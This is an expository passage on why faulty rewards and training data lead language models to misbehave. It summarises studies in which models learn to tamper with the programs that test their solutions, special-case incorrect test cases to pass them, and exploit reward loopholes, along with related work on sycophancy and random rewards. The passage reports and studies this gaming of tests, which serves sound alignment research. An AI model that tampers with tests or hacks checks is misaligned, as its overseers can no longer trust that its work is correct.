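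The rising scores show that the new grader still rewards the bad behaviour, so the intervention replaced one faulty reward with another. Experimenters should therefore repeat the scoring check with the new grader before treating a persistent failure as goal misgeneralization.

The old and new reward models had similar average accuracy on a test set, but average accuracy is a poor guide to how much trouble a reward model will cause. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) helps to explain why. Its main finding is that errors among the highest-scoring answers cause most of the damage. The formula for the best policy multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/c), so a bad answer becomes much more common if the grader places it near the top, but remains rare if the grader overrates it and still scores it poorly. The damage may be hard to see while the model stays close to its starting point, and then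 grow quickly as training moves it further away.

When the fault is a loophole in a program, developers can sometimes remove it. *Steering RL Training* tests several ways of discouraging a model from exploiting a loophole, and compares them with a baseline run in an environment without the loophole. A successful method should produce no more exploitation than the baseline and perform at least as well on the task. The baseline is much like retraining under a corrected reward, because it shows how the model behaves without the incentive to exploit the loophole.

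Earlier training data can determine whether a faulty reward produces a failure. *Countdown-Code* (2026) introduces a task in which a model can either solve a math problem or tamper with the program that tests its solution. The reward depends on passing the tests, and the researchers separately record whether the solution is mathematically correct. Only two of the eight models trained with this reward learned to tamper.

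The researchers then took models that had not learned to tamper and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 example solutions, of which 1.2 percent (fewer than 200) contained tampering. This greatly changed the results of later reinforcement learning. Some of these models now learned to exploit the tests, although the reward had the same fault as before. Removing the bad examples might therefore prevent the failure in some models without correcting the reward.

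### Correct answers with suspicious reasoning

Correct labels and matching prompts are not always enough either. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with one incorrect test case each. The model could pass every test only by writing code that handled the incorrect case separately, which the researchers counted as a hack. They first added an instruction to pass the tests even if that required special handling, and the model hacked in 28 percent of its answers.

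They then sampled up to ten answers per problem to find ones that were not hacks, filtered the results with a language-model judge, and checked many by hand, which caught two or three hacks the judge had missed. The final set had 146 examples. Finally, they removed the instruction encouraging hacks from the prompts and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest answers.

After fine-tuning, the model hacked more often on new problems of the same kind. But when the researchers left the original instruction in the training prompts, fine-tuning on honest answers reduced hacking, as one would expect.

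The cause was probably the reasoning that came before the answers. Every final solution was honest, but about half of the training examples mentioned the test cases, and 32 percent stated an intention to pass them. Because the instruction had been removed, the model was learning to reason about passing tests without being asked to. The researchers suggest that this made it more likely to act on that reasoning. They did not fine-tune a model on the solutions alone, which would have tested the explanation more directly.

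The same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, though, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. The researchers say this effect is almost certainly not why leading models exploit tests today, and they confirmed it only on these programming problems and a multiple-choice version of them.

Neither of the usual explanations fits this failure, because the labels on the final answers were right and the test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems. The researchers distinguish it from goal misgeneralization for the second reason. Adding more problems of the same kind, or grading the solutions more accurately, would leave the suspicious reasoning in the training data. One could call that reasoning a labelling fault only by requiring good answers to come from good reasons,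 the same choice that divided opinion over the pull-request quiz. Changing how prompts frame the task is best treated as a third kind of intervention. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses it for prevention, eliciting an unwanted trait during training to suppress it afterwards.

### Experiments that vary several parts of training

No published study appears to have retrained a language model with the wrong goal under all four combinations of reward and prompts. Clay and colleagues come closest, because they vary both the reward and the prompts in one set of experiments, but they study what models can learn to do rather than which goal the models pursue.

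Clay and colleagues investigated an earlier finding that training with random rewards improved some models' mathematics, even though such rewards contain no information about which answers are right. They trained two base models in the 7-billion-parameter class, one of them specialized in mathematics, with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. Some runs used 100 mathematical prompts, and others used 10,000 prompts on a wide range of subjects. Random rewards could improve performance on the narrow set if the model already tended to give correct answers, apparently because training made its common answers more common. On the broad set, they made the model's output more random and damaged its abilities.

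 The specialized model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the other was OLMo 3, which had not shown the improvement in earlier work.

If a model improves after retraining on narrow prompts under a corrected grader, the experimenter should therefore check that it doesn't improve as much under a random one. The comparison between prompt sets can't separate the effect of variety from that of size, since the broad set was both more varied and 100 times larger.

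Clay and colleagues also show how training can fail even when the reward is correct and the prompts are suitable. They rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which already produced it about 3.5 percent of the time, made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned to produce it reliably. Qwen3-1.7B, which produced it about 0.5 percent of the time, earned the reward too rarely to learn. Giving partial credit for similar text can overcome this problem, so a new reward may help even if the old one rewarded the right behavior.

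Chen and colleagues restricted what their AI agents could change when trying to make a 2-billion-parameter model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to give in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Their comparison is easy to mistake for a test of reward interventions against training-distribution interventions. The table gives the best result from each run, as a share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

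| What the agents could change | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Training data of any permitted kind, with ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 4.5% |
| Public training data only, with ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 6.0% |
| Training data, plus a loss term for learning from the model's own output probabilities | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the training objective mattered more than the data. They use "objective" to mean the loss function that the learning algorithm reduces, not a judgement about which answers deserve reward. In the notation T(R, Λ, σ), they mainly changed T. They present the result as a case study of one failure in one model, with a single run for each row.

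The researchers also tried changing only the data in a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 but could not alter the training method. With about 2,400 examples, the best version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of ten kinds of misbehaviour, compared with 72 percent for the released model. New data can evidently have a large effect, but each example changed both the prompt and what the model was taught to do with it. To find out which change mattered, the researchers would have to test the new prompts with the old standard for answers, and the old prompts with the new standard.
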